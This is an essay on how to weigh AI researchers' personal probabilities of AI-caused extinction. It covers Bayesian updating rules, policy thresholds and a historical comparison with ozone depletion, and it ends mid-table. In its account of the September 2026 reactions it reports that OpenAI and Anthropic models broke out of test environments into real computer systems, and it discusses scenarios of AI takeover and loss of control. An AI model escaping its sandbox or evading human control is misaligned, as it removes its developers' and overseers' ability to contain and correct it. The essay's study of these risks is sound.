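# How much weight to give AI insiders' personal estimates of catastrophe

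## What AI insiders have said and what their numbers mean

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it may kill everyone, and several have put a probability on it. P(doom) is the informal name for one person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers and members of the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning well under uncertainty, used the term for years before it reached the press in 2023. In September 2026 it reached a mass audience, mostly as a single number, 10%. Listeners without inside knowledge cannot check such a number, but they have to decide how much it should change their beliefs or decisions.

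### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Fortune, 2026), but he gave no probability. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they work under, though not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

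Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes a fuller text of his reply, with some qualifications. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising once AI systems improve their own successors, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how the deaths would happen.

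Coxon and Hubinger made slightly different claims. "The end of the decade" falls around 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero. ">10%" sets only a minimum, so a person who privately thought 60% could have written it honestly. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher who joined in, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in The Peak, which covers a wider range of outcomes. The colleagues did agree, but on something less definite than it looked to readers.

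Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put the views at 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's passed 150 million within about two days. Part of the difference was due to Hubinger, who still held his job and ran the relevant research. Events over the preceding summer also contributed. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Americans had also turned against data centers, with at least 71% opposed to one in their own area. The AI researcher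 Nathan Lambert added in Interconnects that Coxon had coordinated an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, though Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected such a large response.

Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Cascades amplify both true and false warnings, so the 150 million views aren't evidence for or against Hubinger's figure, and much of the agreement that followed may be people repeating what they heard.

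### Individual estimates

Better-known people had given figures like Hubinger's for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, gave 10% to 20% in an interview reported in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. At a public event in September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term and then answered 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, gave Australia's ABC News about 20% in July 2023. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published a whole set of probabilities in April 2023. At the other end stands Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, whose figure in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher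 says AI will end humanity* is below 0.01%. Hardly any of these estimates has both a defined outcome and a calendar deadline:

| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | "the next decade" | none stated | Fox LA |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | none ("eventually") | none stated | CBS News |
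| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none stated | Axios |
| Elon Musk | before September 2025 | up to 20% | p(doom), which the outlet explains as AI destroying humanity | none reported | none reported | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none for the catastrophe | none reported | ABC News (Australia) |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 20% | most humans die | ten years after powerful AI exists; no calendar date | assumes realistic efforts at prevention | his own post |
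| Yann LeCun | reported April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none reported | none reported | TechRadar |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for the same line of work, yet LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times smaller than Hinton's. His position had not softened by October 2026, when he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He attributed the summer's incidents to badly designed test environments and gave no new estimate.

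Some of the spread in these estimates is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. Hinton's 10% to 20%, for example, has been given for two different events. In the CBS interview, it was the risk that AI eventually takes control. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, it is the risk of human extinction within three decades. An AI takeover that people survived would count as the first event but not the second.

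Christiano's estimates show how large such gaps can be for one person. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. Including deaths from other causes during the upheaval, such as a more destructive war, raised the chance that most humans die to 20%. He gave 46% to the broadest outcome, that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. Headlines on 3 May 2023 used different figures. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) used the lower range, while a headline in *The Independent* put the chance of "doom" at 50%.

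The same difficulty arises with Musk. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that Musk had told him there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Later that month, Musk told a Chinese broadcaster that AI had about a 90% chance of developing well and a 10% chance of developing badly, as reported in Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). Developing badly could fall well short of destroying humanity, so the two reports don't show whether Musk had changed his mind.

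The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over thirty years would come to about 3.5% per decade, roughly a third of Hubinger's minimum. An estimate with no deadline may cover centuries.

Some estimates are conditional. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming that someone creates superintelligence. An unconditional forecast would multiply that by the chance that someone does, then add the risk from lesser systems. If that chance were 40%, for example, the forecast would be 20% plus the risk from lesser systems. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Christiano says he expects permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and that most people could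 then die. In 2023 he had put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. The 15% therefore already includes an expectation that people will respond to the danger, so it doesn't imply that no response is necessary.

### What a probability of 10% asserts

These figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who sincerely says 10% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. This does not mean that anyone has calculated the figure from a count of past extinctions or from a model. Nor is it a prediction that the event will happen, since the speaker thinks there is a 90% chance it won't. Readers also can't tell from the number alone how firmly the speaker holds it, because one person may reach 10% after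 years of analysis and another may choose it because 1% felt too low and 50% too high.

Several insiders admit that their estimates are rough. Christiano wrote that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023 and recalled that it had been about 20% two years earlier (quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*). Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In 2024 Hinton gave two figures together, more than 50% as his own impression and 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions. A stated estimate may therefore already combine the speaker's own view with those of others.

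People outside the laboratories hear these estimates as firmer than they are. Axios compares them to a Boeing safety chief announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes but misleading about the evidence, because an aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on test flights and component failures, while Hubinger's rests on an argument about systems that do not yet exist. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) goes further in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that a stated probability leads the public to assume expertise and data where there are neither, and that insiders should warn people without numbers. He is right about the data, but dropping the number would leave words such as "serious risk", which someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it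 at 50% could both use in good faith. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert prediction, found that experts who forecast in vague words rarely have to answer for them. His remedy, as Harford describes it, is to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait for the result.

A *base rate* is how often something has happened among past cases of the same kind. If a commuter's train ran late on 20 of the last 100 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 20%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen for the count. Someone who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take to fit could look at all kitchens fitted in the town, or only at those in old houses, and would get different answers. For extinction caused by AI, the narrowest reference class has no past cases. Wider classes, such as dangerous technologies or earlier predictions of doom,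 do have past cases, but people disagree about which class to use.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration can only be shown over many forecasts, so a single forecast of extinction cannot show it. A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that a parcel will arrive today scores 0.04 if it arrives and 0.64 if it does not.

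Harford observes that setting a deadline and waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, and survival would be weak evidence for one forecast over another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at exactly 10% gives survival a probability of 90%, while someone who puts it at 0.01% gives survival 99.99%, so survival would favor the second forecast by a factor of only about 1.1.

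### Sincerity, knowledge and accuracy

Much of the dispute in September 2026 was about whether the insiders meant what they said. Critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that suits large incumbents. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported this charge but countered it with months of conversations with dozens of employees, who had sounded increasingly frightened. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Lambert judges Coxon to be acting in good faith and says that many employees of the leading laboratories hold similar views. His testimony counts for more than an ally's because he thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing.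 All this is good evidence that the insiders are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

Knowledge is harder to assess, because insiders know a great deal about some parts of the question and little more than anyone else about others. Curi and colleagues take them seriously because they see models before release. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing work he leads, so his statement can be taken nearly at face value. His 10% estimate also depends on whether self-improving AI leads to superintelligence, whether it stays unaligned, whether governments step in, and whether such a system would then kill everyone. An alignment researcher has probably thought about these steps for longer than most people, but has not observed any of them. Gold similarly says that narrow expertise in alignment is no substitute for experience of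 biology, infrastructure or government. Lambert disputes the first step, arguing that the case for runaway self-improvement understates the human bottlenecks in building models. He also thinks that life inside the laboratories distorts people's judgment.

Only a record of past predictions could provide direct evidence of whether any of these estimates is accurate. Lambert grants that many insiders have been right "again and again" about what AI would be able to do, but denies that this makes them right about what comes next. The same demand for a record applies to LeCun, whose figure of under 0.01% is as much a personal judgment as Hubinger's and leaves far less room for error. Christiano told readers in 2023 that only one of his numbers, the 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, had much to do with his daily work. He did not recommend deferring to it, and "definitely wouldn't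 recommend deferring to anything else".

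## How far another person's probability should move belief and policy

Christiano advised his readers not to defer to him, but a listener who hears Hubinger say "more than 10%" has still learned something and must decide how much. Decision theorists have worked on this general problem since the 1970s. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, proposed the first theory of consulting experts that fully fits the Bayesian view, on which a probability is a degree of belief that changes with evidence. The listener sets down what they know about the expert, then treats the expert's opinion as data, much as a doctor treats a test result. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, later sorted the many rival methods into a taxonomy.

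### A stated probability as evidence

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. On hearing a speaker give the probability q, the listener multiplies their own odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(speaker says q, if the event will happen) ÷ P(speaker says q, if it will not)

The ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the event is coming, divided by the probability that they would make it if it isn't. If the speaker would say 10% in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener's belief should not change, however senior or sincere the speaker is. A stated probability should therefore change the listener's belief only to the extent that it reflects something the listener did not already know. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes one multiplicative rule of this kind as,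 in effect, adding the other person's evidence to one's own without hearing what it was.

To use the formula, a listener needs some idea of what the speaker would have said without any special information. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) handles this with a "break-even point", the figure that would leave the listener's belief unchanged if that speaker gave it. For example, if an over-optimistic basketball fan would give the home team a 60% chance on no special information, hearing 60% from that fan should not change the listener's estimate, and hearing 55% should lower it slightly. With a break-even point b, the likelihood ratio is q(1 − b) ÷ (1 − q)b. The table applies this, with illustrative figures, to a listener who starts at 1% and hears an insider say 10%.

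| Insider's break-even point | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.45% |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.11% |

The same statement can multiply the listener's belief by ten or cut it by almost nine-tenths. In the lower rows it cuts the belief because insiders are assumed to have started with higher estimates. If people who join safety teams typically arrive believing 20%, one who says 10% after looking closely is mildly reassuring. The last row corresponds to the simplest rule in the literature, multiplying the two probabilities together and rescaling. Morris proved in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) that this is the correct way to use a single calibrated expert's opinion about a continuous quantity. For a yes-or-no question, the rule puts the break-even point at 50%, which is a strange starting estimate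 for the probability of human extinction.

The top row is complete deference. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) defines an expert as someone whose probability the listener would adopt unchanged. According to the paper, for this to be reasonable, the listener must believe that the expert has all of the listener's relevant information, perhaps more, and processes it as the listener would with the right training. A patient with no medical knowledge may roughly meet this condition with a radiologist, but a listener who knows something about how governments respond to emergencies, or about how hard it is to kill everyone with a disease, does not meet it with an alignment researcher.

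The usual reason to move less toward another person's probability is that both people share the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach, who all know that the sun shines there on 80% of days. If two of them say 80%, the third has learned nothing new about the day of the trip. Treating each 80% as fresh evidence would count one fact three times. Most arguments for AI catastrophe are public, so a listener who has read them and settled on 1% has already used them. The insider can then add only what they have seen in private, such as unreleased models and internal test results, and their skill in interpreting it.

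A listener who hasn't met the arguments can learn more from another person's probability than one who has. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so part of the gap between experts' figures may come from what they have read. The listener could skip the number and read the arguments, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople are extremely unlikely to settle a dispute between experts this way, because they lack the experts' training. That is a good objection where the argument depends on technical results, but it has less force for the later steps of an extinction forecast, on which nobody has much training.

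Outsiders cannot inspect an insider's private evidence, so they have to judge how reliable the insider is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' appraisals, interests and biases, and past track records. Agreement from another expert helps only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Interests can distort even honest people's work. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

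He thinks track records may be the best source, because people with no expertise can check them. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown non-experts that they have expertise. Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. Insiders' claims about what AI systems will be able to do by next year can be checked, so a listener has to look at their record on those claims and decide how much it supports trusting their forecasts of extinction.

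### The log-odds rule

Few people can write down a full likelihood ratio for a stranger's opinion. A simpler method is to choose a single weight w between 0 and 1 and move that fraction of the way towards the speaker. The natural scale for the move is log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because evidence that multiplies the odds adds to their logarithm. The rule is then:

new log odds = (1 − w) × own log odds + w × speaker's log odds

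A listener can update on a speaker's probability by multiplying their own odds by (speaker's odds ÷ listener's odds)^w, where w is the weight given to the speaker. Easwaran and colleagues suggest using weights as exponents for speakers of differing expertise, and this rule follows if a speaker who reports the listener's own probability leaves it unchanged. At w = 1 the listener adopts the speaker's probability, as with DeGroot's expert, and at w = 0 the listener ignores the speaker.

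If a listener's probability is 1% and a speaker's is 10%, the listener's odds are 1 to 99 and the speaker's are 1 to 9, which is 11 times as high. Giving the speaker's estimate a weight of 0.25 multiplies the listener's odds by 11^0.25, or about 1.82. This raises them to about 1.8 to 99, a probability of 1.8%. The table compares this rule with a plain weighted average of the two probabilities, again with illustrative weights.

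| Weight | Log-odds rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 5.5% |

Even a listener who gives the insider's estimate the same weight as their own ends up nearer to 3% than to 10%. The choice of rule matters much more for a listener who starts from a very small probability. Someone at one in a million who gives the insider's estimate a weight of 0.1 moves to about three in a million by averaging log odds, but to 1%, a ten-thousandfold increase, by averaging probabilities.

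Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found that averaging agrees with Bayes' theorem under restrictive conditions: the listener has specified only the average figure they expect from the experts, and a certain consistency requirement holds. Averaging because there is a 10% chance that the speaker really knows, and a 90% chance that the number is worthless, ignores the fact that the number is itself evidence about whether the speaker knows. DeGroot notes that, before the expert speaks, the listener's expectation of the expert's figure must equal the listener's own probability. A listener at one in a million must therefore expect a true expert to say 10% or more at most once in 100,000 consultations. Hearing such a figure is a strong sign that the speaker is not a true expert, or that the listener should not have been at one in a million. For a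 listener at 1%, a true expert could say 10% as often as one time in ten, so the figure is only mildly surprising and the choice between the rules matters less.

The second possibility deserves more attention. A probability of one in a million is a very strong claim about a technology with no precedent, and a listener who cannot defend a number that low should raise it before applying any rule.

### Deferring on one component at a time

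Applying a single weight to an insider's forecast means treating the insider as equally well informed about every step of it. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that is either fair or biased two to one towards heads. Two people know this, and each has separate evidence about which it is. Each gives heads 60%. Multiplying and rescaling their probabilities for heads gives 69%, which is impossible because even the biased coin lands heads only two times in three. Their evidence concerns the coin's bias, so they should combine their opinions about the bias and then work out the chance of heads from that, which gives about 62%.

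An extinction forecast has the same structure with more steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider gives a 0.6 chance that superintelligence arrives soon, a 0.35 chance that humans lose control of it if it does, and a 0.5 chance that extinction follows if they lose control. The product is 10.5%. A listener thinks the insider's daily work is relevant to the first estimate but hardly to the other two, which the listener puts at 0.1 and 0.2. If the listener adopts only the insider's first estimate, the result is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.2%. If the listener also adopts the second, reasoning that alignment researchers know something about control, the result is 4.2%.

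A listener who started with 0.3 for the first factor had an original estimate of 0.6%, so deferring completely on that factor doubled it. That has about the same effect as a log-odds weight of 0.24 on the whole forecast. Working by component lets the listener give a reason for the weight and draws attention to what an insider could usefully explain. For example, Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence bears on the second factor, and a listener could raise that factor without accepting his 10% estimate.

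One difficulty with this method is that the factors depend on one another, so a listener who adopts the insider's view of the first may also need to change the second. If superintelligence comes soon, people will have had less time to learn to control it, and a listener who raises the second factor from 0.1 to 0.2 for that reason reaches 2.4%. Multiplying can also mislead, because anyone can lower the product by splitting an argument into more steps and adding a little doubt at each, without learning anything new. And a single chain omits other routes to catastrophe, such as a disaster caused by systems short of superintelligence.

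### What a safe decade would show

Time does little to show which forecaster deserved more weight when the probabilities are as low as 10%. If one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over ten years and another gives it 0.1%, the likelihood ratio between them after a safe decade is 0.90 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.90. A listener who initially found the two equally credible would then favor the second by 53% to 47%. If the listener thinks each forecast applies equally to the next decade, their own estimate of the risk would fall only from about 5.1% to 4.8%.

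The listener needs about 29 independent outcomes of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the first forecaster, because 0.90^29 is just under one-twentieth. Twenty-nine insiders who all gave 10% for the same decade would supply only one outcome, and 29 consecutive decades would take almost three centuries. By contrast, a single failed forecast of 90% gives a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.999, or about 10 to 1 against the forecaster.

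Pointing out that the world is still here is thus a good reply to someone who was nearly certain of catastrophe, but a poor one to someone who said 10%. For the same reason, a bad forecaster who assigns 10% to every frightening possibility will rarely be discredited by any one outcome. The same arithmetic shows the problem with Hubinger's open-ended ">10%". If his private estimate were 60%, a safe decade would count against it, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, but nobody could hold him to that estimate.

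### When a probability is high enough to act on

A listener can leave belief unsettled for a long time, but a government or a company has to do something in the meantime, even if that is nothing. On the usual expected-value test, a measure is worth taking when

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

A policy is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe exceeds that cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk the policy removes. Suppose, for illustration only, that extinction counts as the loss of 8 billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion. A research program that costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk is then worth its cost if the probability exceeds 0.125%. A long halt to development that costs $40 trillion in lost income and removes half of the risk is worth its cost if the probability exceeds 1%.

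With these thresholds, the weight given to an insider's estimate is worth arguing about only where it could move someone across one of them. A listener at 1% already has reason to fund the research, whatever weight they choose. They are also right at the threshold for the halt, so giving even a small weight to an insider's higher estimate takes them past it. A skeptic at 0.01% who hears 10% moves to 0.06% with a weight of 0.25, which justifies neither measure. A weight of 0.5 takes the skeptic to 0.33%, enough for the research but not for the halt.

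Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work through a much fuller version of this comparison, including the enormous wealth that a well-aligned AI might produce. They find that for a planner acting for all of humanity, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and if nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to build the technology. This preference can reverse only if human wellbeing has no upper limit, so that enough wealth could outweigh the loss of everyone who would have lived. Their analysis addresses what to do given a probability and provides no reason to believe Hubinger's figure over LeCun's.

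The share of risk a policy would remove is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of catastrophe, and p(doom) figures seldom include it. Christiano's estimates are a partial exception. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% without any prevention and 15% with the efforts he expected, which implies that those efforts would remove about 70% of the risk, but he was not estimating the effect of any single law.

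### Whether governments may act on such numbers

The expected-value test takes the probability as given. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can justify one. They argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic only by counting past cases, deriving the probability from a trusted theory, or appealing to personal judgment. The first two are possible for asteroid risk, because astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen and physics describes what a large one would do. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that scoring cannot expose people who overestimate rare events, and that those who offer estimates may already be unusually worried.

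Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that policy based on such estimates lacks legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they hold, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the open release of AI models burdens the companies and users who benefit from them, and owes those people a better explanation than an insider's estimate of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision makers. They also doubt that officials understand the figures. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what they would call optimistic.

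Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the concern must show that such a catastrophe is extraordinarily improbable, and he thinks few of those who dismiss it have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

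Price's historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100. The case strongly supports listening to insiders, but Price concedes that it differs from AI in an important way. The Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted and had expert knowledge of the component that mattered, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave.

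Each side puts the burden of proof on the other. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price treats AI risk as an emergency room treats a possible heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction as a court treats a conviction, and say that whoever wants to limit freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction.

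Part of the conflict disappears once we specify the policy. At Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss from the illustrative $8,000 trillion catastrophe is $800 million, so removing 1% of the risk would be worth $8 million. That would pay for a research group but falls far short of justifying a halt to development. Price's principle is a good reason not to ridicule the subject or refuse to study it, but it gives little guidance beyond that. His aviation comparison is also loose, because an accident rate per flight does not translate into a rate for a technology that people develop once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They object to expensive, coercive measures, because the case for those depends mostly on the risk estimate.

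For those measures, Narayanan and Kapoor's case has a weakness, which a reader pointed out beneath the essay. If the forecasts are unreliable, the risk may be higher than a government assumes as well as lower. A government that thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should act as if it were about 5%. To stay below the 1% threshold for a halt, it would have to be about 90% confident in the lower figure. Allowing AI development to continue also exposes people to a risk they have not agreed to, so a government that does nothing owes an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the even chance is another invented number, and that a presumption of liberty exists for cases in which nobody can show who is right. That answer is reasonable for restrictions on people who endanger only themselves. It is weaker where the alleged danger falls on everyone else, although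 the state would still need public evidence of the danger, and an insider's unexplained 10% is poor evidence of that kind.

Uncertainty about how much risk a restriction would remove also weakens the case for restriction. Another reader observed that policy needs an estimate of what an intervention would change, which a p(doom) does not supply. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the forecast risk would be almost zero, but they would still need to deflect the asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but leave the argument for a later essay. By their own standards, that judgment lacks support from past cases or theory, but the possibility that they are right still matters. If a halt is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, its expected benefit is zero at every probability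 of doom, and raising a government's estimate from 1% to 10% would give it no reason to impose one.

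## Warnings that came true: the ozone layer and pandemics

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a risk estimate based on a trusted theory or a count of past cases. The ozone warning began as a theory that other scientists could test, and pandemic warnings rest mainly on a count of past pandemics. In both cases, critics accused the experts of alarmism, and serious harm followed. These cases were picked because the danger proved real, so they can't show how often expert warnings are right. They can still show which parts of a warning held up, and what a listener could have checked before anyone knew the outcome.

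### The ozone theory and its first tests

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers sold from the 1930s as refrigerants and later as spray-can propellants, because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of them, CFC-11, in the air from England to Antarctica. The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched everything industry had ever made. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gas would end up, and in 1973 he and a new colleague, Mario Molina, began calculating this.

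Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, recounts the reasoning, which was largely a process of elimination. Sunlight breaks up colored gases quickly, rain washes out soluble ones within months, and oxidation destroys most of the rest. None of this works on CFCs. Molina and Rowland concluded that the gases would drift for decades until they reached a height of about 30 km, where harsh ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

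Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is not used up when it breaks down ozone, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in 1974 and recommended a worldwide ban on producing CFCs.

Rowland had worked on radioactivity and Molina on lasers, and neither had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry. The manufacturers had the most experience of CFCs and had started a joint research program in 1972, before anyone had evidence of harm, but their experience gave them no special knowledge of the main danger. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Joe Farman, who led the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that a conventional risk assessment in 1965 would have cleared CFCs. Laboratory papers from 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine helps decompose ozone, but assessors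 would have dismissed this hint of danger because ozone outnumbers CFCs by at least 10,000 to 1 at the relevant heights.

Early skeptics doubted that CFC-11 could reach the stratosphere, because it is 4.7 times as heavy as air. They also suspected that some unknown process nearer the ground was removing it. Molina and Rowland had already calculated how the concentration of CFC-11 should fall with height. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect air samples, and the measurements closely matched the calculated curve. Checking for an unknown removal process took longer, because it required years of worldwide measurements. Molina and Rowland had calculated that CFC-11 would last 40 to 60 years in the atmosphere and that CFC-12 would last 75 to 150. The best later estimates are 45 and 100 years.

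A listener in 1975 did not have to decide how far to trust Rowland personally, because the theory made predictions about the atmosphere that others could check within a year or so, long before the predicted harm. The balloon measurements confirmed one link in the argument, though they did not show that ozone was disappearing. A listener can similarly accept an expert's view of one component of a forecast without accepting the rest.

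### The official estimates

In June 1975, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* promising to stop making any CFCs that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard through ozone depletion. It did not specify what evidence would count as reputable. According to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977), the academy, which advises the US government, recommended in September 1976 that regulation be delayed for further study, but by no more than two years. The United States adopted rules against CFCs in spray cans in 1977, under a law that required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

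Estimates of the expected loss then rose and fell for a decade. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Academy had more than doubled its 1976 figure, while a British government report doubted that such figures meant much. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues) traced the later estimates in a 1985 international assessment. The table shows the projected worldwide loss of total ozone if CFC use continued at about the then-current rate.

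| Year | Assessment | Eventual loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% | Jacobs |
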